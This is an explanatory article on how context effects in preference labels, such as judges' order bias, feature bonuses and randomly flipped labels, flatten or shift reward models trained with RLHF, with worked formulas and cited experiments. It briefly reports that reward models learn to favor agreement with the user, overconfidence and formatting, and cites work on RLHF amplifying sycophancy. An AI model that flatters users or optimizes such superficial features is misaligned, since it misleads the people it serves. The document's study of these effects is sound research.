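# When context effects in preference labels act as noise and when they bias the learned reward

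## How comparisons become a reward, and what a context effect is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models toward behavior that is hard to write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to a prompt a judge (a person or another AI model) preferred. They use these labels to train a reward model, which gives every response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores.

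A preference label depends on how good the two responses are and on the circumstances of the comparison, such as which response came first and how long the other one was. Some of these influences average out when a developer fits a reward model to many thousands of labels. Others become part of the learned reward, and the final training step then optimizes the language model for them. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how labels turn into scores and how scores turn into behavior.

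### From labels to scores

When many judges compare the same two responses, they usually disagree about which is better. If a share p of them prefers response A, the log-odds of preferring A are ln(p/(1 − p)). An even split has log-odds of 0, a 73 percent majority for A about 1, and an 88 percent majority about 2. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns log-odds back into a probability.

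The Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption behind reward models, is that the log-odds equal the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Only differences between scores matter here, since adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The true gap, Δ, is the difference that developers want the labels to measure.

To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, averaged over all the labels:

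loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A reward model's loss on a label is 0.31 if it scores the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. If 80 percent of judges prefer A to B, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the fitted difference between their scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The fitted difference therefore reflects how lopsided the labels are, regardless of the cause. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula to link labels to scores.

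Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Each judge adds a personal error to the score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, and that distribution is the same for every pair of responses, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. A judge who favors long answers violates the second condition, because the distribution then shifts toward the longer response in each pair.

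Sun and colleagues also point out that in reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. One comparison is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to generalize through response features, which are properties of the text such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression of the labels on the feature differences between the two responses. The weight on length then reflects how strongly labels across the dataset vary with length after accounting for the other features.

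### What the fit converges to when labels break the model

Real labels need not obey the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers fit it anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they get. The answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when the two match. Apart from constants that do not affect the fit, the average loss equals

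average over pairs of KL(observed preference probability ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B)))

where each pair counts in proportion to how often the dataset compares it. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed preferences, with the frequently compared pairs pulling hardest.

An experiment with synthetic data supports this. Pukdee and colleagues constructed two sets of preferences with the same closest Bradley–Terry model, one that followed the Bradley–Terry formula and one that did not, and trained on samples of 128 to 131,072 comparisons. In both settings, the learned scores approached those of the closest model. But at the largest sample, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the preferences that broke the formula, compared with 2.8 points for those that followed it. More labels bring the scores closer to the best Bradley–Terry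 fit, but that fit may still describe the judges' preferences poorly.

The compromise can even rank responses in the wrong order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. Judges notice some differences more readily than others, but the majority picks the better response in every pair. The result below uses one choice of numbers from Xing's example, with each pair compared equally often.

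| Pair | True gap | Judges who prefer the better response | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first, although A is better and beats it head to head, because B's win over C is large and easily noticed. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons of A with B and keeps the same judges, the fit puts A ahead by about 0.09. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever no Bradley–Terry model captures the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developer sampled for comparison.

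When all pairs are equally common, the order is simpler to predict. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or perhaps the day of the week. They prove that the fit averages over hidden context and ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the others. In the example above, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 64 percent, so B ranks first. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score. Training sets do not meet these conditions exactly, and the doubled A–B comparisons show what can happen when pairs are not drawn uniformly.

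Borda count does not account for how much is at stake for each judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of users have this preference, an answer that mentions the grant loses 80 percent of its comparisons with one that does not. The fitted reward ranks it lower no matter how much the grant would help the other 20 percent. However, they also prove that if hidden context adds errors that are independent and identically distributed across responses, then under a mild condition on the errors' shape, the fitted reward preserves the order of the average scores.

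Xing tested how well the Bradley–Terry model fits real votes, using 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. A single score per chatbot cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The circular part of the votes made up 4.2 percent of their variation, against 2.5 percent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). For these votes, the test rejects Bradley–Terry and any other model that gives each chatbot a single score, though the misfit is small. The excess also weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins, and pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce circles by itself. Even a good fit does not guarantee that the scores measure quality.

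### From scores to behavior

A policy, in this setting, is the probability with which a language model gives each possible response to a prompt. In the last step of RLHF, developers look for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies times a weight β, the KL coefficient. As Lambert derives, the optimum has a closed form:

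new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula makes it easy to see what a reward difference does. Take two responses that start out equally likely, with scores one point apart. At β = 1 the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A smaller β means stronger optimization. (Some authors use β for the inverse of this quantity, among them Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.)

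Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the starting policy and keep the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues give an exact expression for the result, which depends on the reward only through each response's rank. With N = 16, the selected response has about an 81 percent chance of being in the top tenth of the policy's responses by reward.

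These two procedures react differently to a distorted reward. If context effects halve every reward difference, the order of the responses stays the same, so best-of-N makes the same choices. The KL-regularized policy stays closer to the reference policy than it otherwise would, but the developer can undo this by halving β. Sun and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a reward model only has to get the order right. That is strictly true for best-of-N, but it holds for the KL-regularized policy only if the distortion scales all differences by the same factor, because no single β can correct for uneven scaling.

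A bonus that the reward gives to one kind of response multiplies the odds of that kind by exp(bonus/β), which grows without limit as β falls. How often that kind appears overall also depends on the rest of the reward, through a covariance that Shapira and colleagues derive.

### Context effects and two questions to ask of them

A context effect is any influence on a preference label that comes from the circumstances of the comparison and not from the true gap. These effects also occur outside AI training. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) examined records of 136 real whisky tastings, each with seven whiskies. Drinkers rated the last whisky highest and voted it their favorite more often.

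If the hosts had shuffled the order at every tasting, each whisky would have come last equally often, and over enough tastings none would have gained an advantage from its position. In fact, the stronger whiskies tended to come later. Quigley-McBride and colleagues controlled for this and still found an effect of position. Someone with only the ratings and the bottle labels could not have controlled for it, and would have attributed part of the position effect to alcohol. Shuffling would not have changed the drinkers' habit, only its connection to the whisky's strength.

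With this in mind, one can put two questions to any context effect in preference data.

1. After averaging over presentations, does the preference probability still rise with the true gap alone?
2. If not, does the leftover follow a feature that the reward model can see?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the responses keep their true order. When A is truly better than B, A has the larger gap over every third response, so it wins more often than B does against each of them and has the higher Borda count. The context effect then acts as label noise, meaning that its errors favor no kind of response when averaged over presentations. It causes flattening, which shrinks the fitted differences toward zero but keeps their order. The simplest candidate for such an effect is a judge that favors one position when a coin flip decides which response comes first. For Xing's three responses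 the answer is no, because a true gap of 1 produced a 60 percent majority in one pair and an 88 percent majority in another.

The second question matters because a reward model's score can depend only on the text it is given. Labels might also depend on the hour at which a judge worked, which the text doesn't include. If the hour is unrelated to which responses the judge saw, its influence will look like extra noise. But if judges happened to see the long responses late in the day, length would be correlated with the hour. The reward model would then learn a reward shift, a bonus or penalty attached to a response feature because of a context effect.

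It is tempting to think that a feature must go along with quality before a reward model will pick it up. Some do enter that way: *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that models may learn to favor technical jargon because it is common in the preferred responses of the training data. But correlation with quality is not necessary. It is enough that the feature moves labels. Xing shows this for judges who add a bonus s to a response according to its properties. If k is the weight that the judges give to the true gap, then

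log-odds of preferring A to B = k × Δ + s(A) − s(B)

and the scores k × (true score) + s satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

Suppose k is 1, judges add 0.8 to any response with a bulleted list, and lists are equally common among good and bad responses. The reward model will still learn to add 0.8 for a list. If A is better by 0.5 but only B has a list, the fitted difference is −0.3, and 57 percent of the labels favor B. If the two responses start out equally likely, B ends up 1.35 times as likely as A at β = 1 and 20 times as likely at β = 0.1. The labels fit the formula perfectly, so a goodness-of-fit test would not reveal the problem. More labels of the same kind would not help either, because, as Xing proves, choice probabilities alone cannot separate what judges value from what merely sways them.

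Human labels do seem to contain directional influences like these. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish judges who have no preference from judges whose answers vary systematically with factors like wording or presentation order. In their data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that favored no side should mostly have canceled out in those means. But removing annotators also changes whose values the data represent, so the shift doesn't measure context effects alone.

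Reward models are known to favor many features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds overconfidence, agreement with the user and redundant whitespace. To learn how each preference got into the reward, one has to go back to the comparisons and find out what influenced the labels.

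## A judge that favors one position, shown responses in random order

Many judges favor either the response they read first or the one they read last. If the order of each pair is random, this bias helps neither response on average, because each is equally likely to be in the favored position. But it still makes the majorities in the labels smaller than they should be, which shrinks the reward differences that a developer fits to them.

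### The order-effect model

In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons in which order matters. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply their model to AI judges, with a separate order bias b for each judge:

log-odds of preferring A = Δ + b when A comes first

log-odds of preferring A = Δ − b when A comes second

A positive b favors the response shown first, and a negative b favors the one shown second. If the two responses are equally good, the judge picks the first with probability σ(b), which is 73 percent when b = 1.

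Suppose b is 1 and A is better than B by 1. A judge without order bias would prefer A 73.1 percent of the time. This judge prefers A 88.1 percent of the time when A comes first and 50 percent of the time when A comes second. Because a coin flip decides the order, no feature of the responses can predict it, so the reward model has to fit the average of the two rates, 69.0 percent.

The average falls below 73.1 percent because coming first raises A's chance of being chosen by only 15 points, while coming second lowers it by 23. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle and levels off toward 100 percent, so the favored slot always raises the better response's chance by less than the other slot lowers it.

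### Why each pair keeps its order

In general, the share of labels that favor A under random order is

m(Δ) = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)]

At Δ = 0, m equals ½ because σ(b) and σ(−b) add up to one. It also increases with Δ, because its slope is the average of two sigmoid slopes, which are always positive. The majority therefore favors the better response in every pair, whatever the value of b, as Cai and colleagues also prove.

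Averaged over presentation orders, the preference probability still depends only on the true gap and increases with it, so this kind of order bias acts as label noise. The same holds for a pool of judges with different biases, as long as pairs are assigned to judges at random, because an average of increasing functions is also increasing. Under the conditions of the Borda count theorem, the learned reward therefore ranks all responses correctly.

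### How much the gaps shrink

The next step is to turn the averaged share back into log-odds. Putting the two sigmoids over a common denominator, and dividing A's share by B's, gives

odds of A = e^Δ × (e^Δ + cosh b) / (1 + e^Δ × cosh b)

Here cosh b is short for (e^b + e^(−b))/2, which equals 1 when b is zero and grows as b moves away from zero in either direction. Taking logarithms,

averaged log-odds = Δ − ln[(1 + e^Δ × cosh b) / (e^Δ + cosh b)]

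The second term is the amount by which order bias reduces a positive gap. It depends on b only through cosh b, so a judge that favors the second slot by 1 reduces the gap by the same amount as one that favors the first slot by 1.

For small gaps, the formula approximately multiplies Δ by 2/(1 + cosh b), which equals 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)). With b = 1 the factor is 0.786, so small gaps shrink by about 21 percent. For large gaps, the terms with e^Δ dominate, and the reduction approaches a constant, ln cosh b, which is about 0.43 for b = 1. A true gap of 6 then becomes 5.57, a reduction of about 7 percent.

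A judge with a higher temperature would divide all log-odds by the same number. Order bias shrinks small gaps by a larger fraction than large ones, so no single temperature describes it exactly. A single temperature is a good approximation only if most gaps in the dataset are of similar size.

The flattening can also differ between kinds of prompts. If a developer uses a heavily biased judge for coding questions and a mildly biased one for essays, the fitted reward differences will be smaller for code. A single KL coefficient will then produce weaker optimization on code than on essays.

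### Three responses that do not add up

If responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge has b = 1, then under random order A beats B in 69.0 percent of labels, B beats C in 69.0 percent, and A beats C in 84.2 percent. The log-odds are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.67. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A beating C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.60, so no set of scores reproduces all three percentages.

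If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit makes the predicted win rates of each response add up to the observed ones. With a spacing of d between neighbors, the condition for A is

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.690 + 0.842

which gives d ≈ 0.82. The fitted scores are then 1.64, 0.82 and 0. They predict 69.4 percent for the neighboring pairs and 83.8 percent for A against C, so every prediction is within half a percentage point of the labels, compared with errors of 13 points in Xing's example.

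Cai and colleagues prove that if b is not zero and at least three responses have all been compared with one another, no set of scores reproduces the order-averaged preferences, except for rare coincidences in the true scores. They call a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data "generically misspecified". They add that the best approximation need not be bad, and that for small b it behaves much like a rescaling.

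A reward model that scores responses by their features has the same problem. If one unit of a feature adds 1 to the true score, the weight that best fits the labels is 0.80 per unit when two responses differ by one unit and 0.84 per unit when they differ by two. A single weight fitted to both kinds of pairs will fall between these values.

The mismatch can matter more when comparisons are sparse. Suppose that A is better than a baseline response by 4.0, but judges compared them only through a chain of three intermediate responses, in steps of 1.0. Each step has a fitted gap of 0.80, so A's fitted lead over the baseline is about 3.21. Suppose also that B is better than the baseline by 3.8 and that judges compared those two directly. The fitted gap is then 3.39, so B wrongly ranks above A even though the majority is correct for every pair compared. Drawing pairs uniformly prevents this.

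### A judge that sometimes ignores the content

Order bias can take a cruder form. Imagine a judge that usually compares the responses without any bias, but on a fraction q of comparisons ignores them and picks the first slot. Under random order, those picks are coin tosses between A and B:

share of labels for A = (1 − q) × σ(Δ) + q/2

Flipping an unbiased judge's labels at random with probability q/2 gives the same formula, so results from reward models trained on randomly flipped labels apply directly to this judge.

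However much better A is, it cannot win more than 1 − q/2 of the labels, so the fitted gap cannot exceed ln((2 − q)/q). The table compares this judge with one that has an order bias of 1, with q set to 21.4 percent so that the two are equivalent for near-ties. The last column shows a judge that differs from an unbiased one only in temperature.

| True gap | Log-odds with b = 1 | Log-odds when the judge ignores content 21.4% of the time | Log-odds at a higher temperature |
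|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 1.98 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 5.57 | 2.10 | 4.72 |

All three judges preserve the ranking within every pair. But the one that sometimes ignores content cannot produce log-odds above 2.12, so its labels barely distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 6.

Data that record each response's slot can distinguish the two kinds of order bias. A judge with b = 1 picks the first slot less often as the gap grows, in 73 percent of ties, 61 percent of pairs with a gap of 2 and 52 percent of pairs with a gap of 4. The judge that ignores content 21.4 percent of the time picks the first slot in 61 percent of pairs at every gap.

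Older evidence on GPT-4 looks more like the first pattern. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping the responses significantly affected GPT-4's verdicts when their scores were at most 1 point apart, but the verdicts were relatively stable when the scores were at least 3 points apart.

### The cost in labels

Order bias makes the labels less sensitive to true differences in quality, so developers need more labels to find out which of two similar responses is better. The number they need depends on how sensitive the labels are to the true difference and how much they vary by chance.

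Near a tie, an unbiased judge's share of labels for A rises by 0.25 for each unit of true gap. With b = 1, it rises by only 0.197. If the developer ignores the order, the variance of a single label is 0.25 in both cases. The required number of labels is proportional to the inverse square of this rate, so the developer needs (0.25/0.197)², or about 1.6, times as many labels from the biased judge.

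Recording the order recovers part of the loss. Once the developer knows which response came first, the labels are easier to predict, and their variance around the prediction is 0.197 instead of 0.25. The cost is then 0.25/0.197, or about 1.3 times as many labels as with an unbiased judge. The cost rises quickly with the size of the bias:

| Order bias b | Ties in which the judge picks the favored slot | Share of a small gap that remains | Loss on large gaps | Labels needed if order is ignored | Labels needed if order is modeled |
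|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 0.12 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 0.43 | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 2 | 88% | 42% | 1.33 | 5.7× | 2.4× |
| 3 | 95% | 18% | 2.31 | 31× | 5.5× |

A developer who collects many labels on one pair can also reduce the noise by showing the pair exactly half the time in each order, instead of choosing the order at random for each label. The average is still flattened, because it mixes the same two probabilities.

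To undo it, one has to average the log-odds and not the probabilities. In the first example, A won 88.1 percent of labels from the first slot and 50 percent from the second, which correspond to log-odds of 2 and 0. Their average is 1, the true gap, and half their difference is b. With only one label per pair, a developer can get the same correction by adding the order bias to the training loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + b) if the chosen response came first

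loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − b) if it came second

The fit estimates b along with the rewards, provided that the comparisons are designed so that the two can be distinguished. When the order is random, estimating b requires almost no extra labels for near-ties. But the correction requires a record of the order. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that relabeling the preferred response as the first one erases that record. A dataset that stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response also lacks it.

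### Flattening in real judges

Liu and colleagues tested the near-tie formula on AI judges that rank chatbots. They measured each judge's sensitivity, which is how much its log-odds change with a difference in quality. D is the share of ties in which the judge picks the first response minus the share in which it picks the second. Omitting order from the fit should multiply sensitivity by about 1 − D², which equals 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)). If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 90 percent of the time, D is 0.8 and 36 percent of the sensitivity remains.

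They estimated the order biases of 18 judges and the quality scores of the chatbots on 594 prompts. On 198 other prompts, they then fitted each judge's sensitivity twice, once without order bias and once with the earlier estimate of it. The ratio of the two sensitivities was usable for 15 judges. Including order bias raised the fitted sensitivity for 14 of them, for example from 0.36 to 0.67 for Llama-4-Scout. On a log scale, the correlation between the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predicted ones (95 percent interval 0.98 to 1.08).

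Part of this agreement follows algebraically, because both sensitivities come from the same labels and the same logistic formula. The result also shows that quality gaps in real data are small enough for the near-tie approximation to work, but it is weaker evidence that b is constant across pairs.

Order bias can make a judge that is sensitive to quality look insensitive, so developers who screen judges may drop it by mistake. On UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, Mixtral-8x7B was the second least sensitive of 20 judges in the fit that ignored order bias, but ranked 15th once the fit included order bias. Other judges are in fact insensitive. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99 percent of its judgments on pairs shown in both orders, and in the test on separate prompts its sensitivity was zero even after the correction.

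A common precaution is to ask an AI judge about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) averaged the judge's two preference probabilities and used the result as the target for training reward models. This removes the randomness of showing each pair in only one order, but the target is then exactly m(Δ), so all of the flattening remains. Liu and colleagues found that swapping and averaging left Llama-4-Scout with 54 percent of its corrected sensitivity and gemma-3n-E4B with 71 percent.

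### How large order bias is

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith combined 27,734 response pairs from three collections of human preferences, randomized the order within each pair and asked three AI models to judge them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response in 61.2 percent of pairs, GPT-5.1 in 53.1 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1 percent. All three departures from 50 percent were statistically significant. The responses people had preferred were split almost exactly evenly between first and second position, but this split doesn't measure people's order bias, because Wedgwood and colleagues randomized the order after people had chosen.

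Reading b directly from an overall figure like 61.2 percent understates it, by an amount that depends on how many of the pairs are close. Many pairs are not close, and in those the judge picks the better response from either slot. If every pair were a tie, 61.2 percent would imply an order bias of 0.46 toward the second slot, and small gaps would shrink by 5 percent. If every pair had a true gap of 2, the same figure would imply a bias of about 1.0, and small gaps would shrink by about 22 percent. A judge that ignored the content and picked the second slot 22 percent of the time would also produce 61.2 percent.

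Showing the same pair in both orders is more informative. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 this way on summaries of Reddit posts. The largest model chose the same slot both times in 18 percent of pairs, the middle one in 21 percent and the smallest in 56 percent. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first slot, and the other two nearly always chose the second. Human annotators had labeled these pairs with high confidence, so the models would probably have chosen the same slot more often on closer pairs. These models are now several generations old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

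Some newer judges still depend heavily on order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested RRM-7B, a judge that reasons before it answers, on an instruction-following benchmark. The judge's accuracy was 29.6 percent in one fixed order, 75.8 percent with every pair reversed and 51.0 percent in random order.

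Such a large swing suggests that the benchmark usually puts the better response in the same slot. If it always does, the two accuracies correspond to log-odds of −0.87 and 1.14. Half their difference gives a rough estimate of 1.0 for the size of b, and their average gives a gap of only 0.14. The true bias is probably larger, because this calculation treats all pairs as equally close. In random order, the judge's labels on this benchmark were only slightly more accurate than chance.

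Xu and colleagues also trained their own judge on pairs in shuffled order. Across six benchmarks, its accuracy changed by an average of 1.27 points between orders, compared with 22.08 points for RRM-7B. An earlier judge of similar design varied by only 2.47 points, so the comparison with RRM-7B does not show how much of the stability came from shuffling.

A judge trained on pairs in random order can still favor one position. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes such an evaluator. An earlier version of the work reported 94.9 percent accuracy, but its test always put the preferred reply first. When the researchers ran 8,552 test pairs in both orders, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first in 75.8 percent of them. With test pairs in random order, its accuracy would have been between 57.1 and 65.1 percent, depending on the stage of training.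 At the stages when the bias was large, averaging the evaluator's scores over both orders gave higher accuracy than random order, as one would expect if order bias acts as noise.

Some verdicts change after a swap by chance rather than because of the new order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave two AI judges identical inputs, at a setting that lets their answers vary. On average over 29 questions, the verdict flipped 13.3 percent of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Most questions produced few flips, but on one question GPT-4.1-mini's verdict flipped 56 percent of the time. The first response won the majority of trials on 72 percent of the questions with GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.024). With GPT-4.1-mini it did so on 59 percent, which could easily be chance. Without repeated trials in the same order, a swap test would count some of these random flips as order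 bias.

The evidence on people comparing responses is more reassuring. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected about 90,000 human evaluations of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages, and repeated 10 percent of the pairwise comparisons with the responses swapped. On average, human and GPT-4 verdicts each stayed the same in more than 90 percent of cases, and neither favored one position overall. However, each human verdict was the majority vote of three annotators, who could also declare a tie. When one response is clearly better, a majority vote often overrules a single annotator swayed by the order, so individual annotators, whose labels many preference datasets use directly, may be less consistent.

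An even split between the slots does not rule out order bias. If a judge favors the first slot by 1 on half of the prompts and the second slot by 1 on the other half, it chooses each slot equally often overall. Small reward gaps still shrink by 21 percent, because the shrinkage is the same whether b is positive or negative.

The same can happen in a pool of judges. Cai and colleagues estimated b for 21 AI judges and found that it varied substantially in size and sign. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimated an average bias of 0.165 toward the second slot on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for comparing chatbots, with a standard deviation of 0.337 across judges. The printed 95 percent interval for the average, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign may be a misprint for a minus, since only then would the interval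 be centered on the estimate. An average bias of 0.165 would shrink small gaps by less than 1 percent. A bias of about 0.5, one standard deviation further from zero, would shrink them by 6 percent.

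## Reward models trained on randomly flipped labels

Experiments with randomly flipped labels show how a judge that sometimes ignores the responses affects real reward models. Flattening preserves the order of the rewards when data is unlimited, but some of that order can be lost with the limited number of labels developers have.

### What flips cost in labels

Randomly flipping a fraction s of all labels multiplies a response's lead over an even split by 1 − 2s. With 30 percent of labels flipped, a 60 percent majority becomes 54 percent. A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Near a tie, n labels carry only as much information as n × (1 − 2s)² clean ones, and the loss is greater for lopsided pairs. Flipping 10, 30 or 45 percent of labels leaves at most 64, 16 or 1 percent of the information, respectively.

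*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) describes an early experiment in which added label noise did more harm at higher noise rates. The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a small language model on summaries and chat replies, with labels from a larger reward model. At noise rates below 30 percent, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise but made the model slightly worse at 50 percent.

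Gao and colleagues tested uniform flips, flips concentrated among near-ties, and random errors in the reward itself, and found that all three did similar harm at equal rates. They concluded that only the amount of noise matters, not its type, but none of the types they tested favored any response feature. Discarding pairs with a small reward gap helped against noise concentrated in those pairs, but not against uniform flips, which are just as common among clear-cut pairs.

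### Flipping labels in a human preference dataset

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested in more detail how reversed preferences affect a reward model. Wu first had fifty participants compare chatbot replies and then explain their choices, but on some trials the page showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps.

The labels came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Wu made five versions of the 160,800 training labels, with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of them reversed, and trained two models on each. DeBERTa (86 million parameters) was trained with five random seeds and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) with three. Each training run made one pass through the data. Wu then measured accuracy on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels, counting a pair as correct when the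 model scored the human-preferred reply higher.

| Labels flipped | Share of a small gap that remains in theory | Clean labels with the same information, near a tie | Drop in DeBERTa's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 103,000 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 60% | 58,000 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 26,000 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 17.4 |

Flipping 50 percent of the labels makes them random, and accuracy fell to chance. The model trained on unflipped labels must therefore have been right about 67 percent of the time. A model trained with 30 percent of the labels flipped kept most of that advantage over guessing.

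The reward margin, the average score difference between the preferred and the rejected reply, fell much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the results at the five flip rates and estimated that the margin halved with 16.3 percent of labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma. As one would expect from flattening, the share of test pairs that a model ranked correctly by a wide margin fell from 39 percent with clean labels to almost zero with 50 percent flipped, while wide-margin errors did not become more common.

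The halving points don't match the theory exactly. If a reward model reproduced the label shares perfectly, small gaps would halve at 25 percent flips and large ones sooner. Gemma's margin halved at a higher flip rate than this predicts, but that figure depends heavily on the fitted curve, because Wu tested no rate between 30 and 50 percent. After a single pass through the data, score differences may also depend on how far training has progressed. Wu suggests that larger models withstand noise better, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate.

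The labels in HH-RLHF were noisy before any were flipped. Its researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons, from which Wu infers that 10 to 15 percent of the original labels were wrong. The true figure could be higher, because 63 percent agreement would imply an error rate of about 24 percent for each group if both erred independently and equally often.

The ranking of many pairs can also change with little change in accuracy. With 10 percent of labels flipped, DeBERTa ordered 11.3 percent of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, although its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. These figures imply that about 6.1 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2 percent from wrong to right. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the models disagreed on 20.4 percent of pairs. The flips may not account for all of these differences, because retraining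 on clean labels with a new random seed would probably reorder some pairs too.

A developer could detect the damage by comparing the reward model with one trained on unflipped labels. Wu made this comparison with McNemar's test, which checks whether two models make significantly different numbers of errors on the same pairs. The test detected a difference in 64 percent of comparisons when 10 percent of labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20 percent or more were flipped. But developers rarely have a model they know was trained on clean labels.

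### Selecting responses with the corrupted models

To see how the flips affect optimization, Wu sampled 64 replies to each of 200 prompts from another language model, Gemma-3n-E4B. Each corrupted reward model picked the reply it scored highest among the first N, for N from 1 to 64, and the clean reward model then scored that pick. With clean labels, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew and was about zero at 50 percent.

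Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so flattening alone can't explain this loss. The corrupted models must have ranked some replies differently, as one would expect when a fixed number of labels carries less information.

Each reward model's own score kept rising with N, including the score from the model trained on random labels. This would happen with any score, even a random number, because the maximum of a larger sample tends to be higher. A developer who tracks only the reward being optimized therefore cannot tell a useful reward model from a useless one.

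The clean model is an imperfect standard for comparison because it learned from the same human labels. If those labels favor an irrelevant feature, the experiment counts that feature as quality.

### Does noise create a preference for length?

One of Wu's findings seems to show that random flips favor longer replies, contrary to the idea that they favor no kind of response. Across all 17,104 test replies, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.22 at 10 and 20 percent flips and 0.29 at 30 percent. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50 percent and concludes that a model trained on pure noise ranks replies by length.

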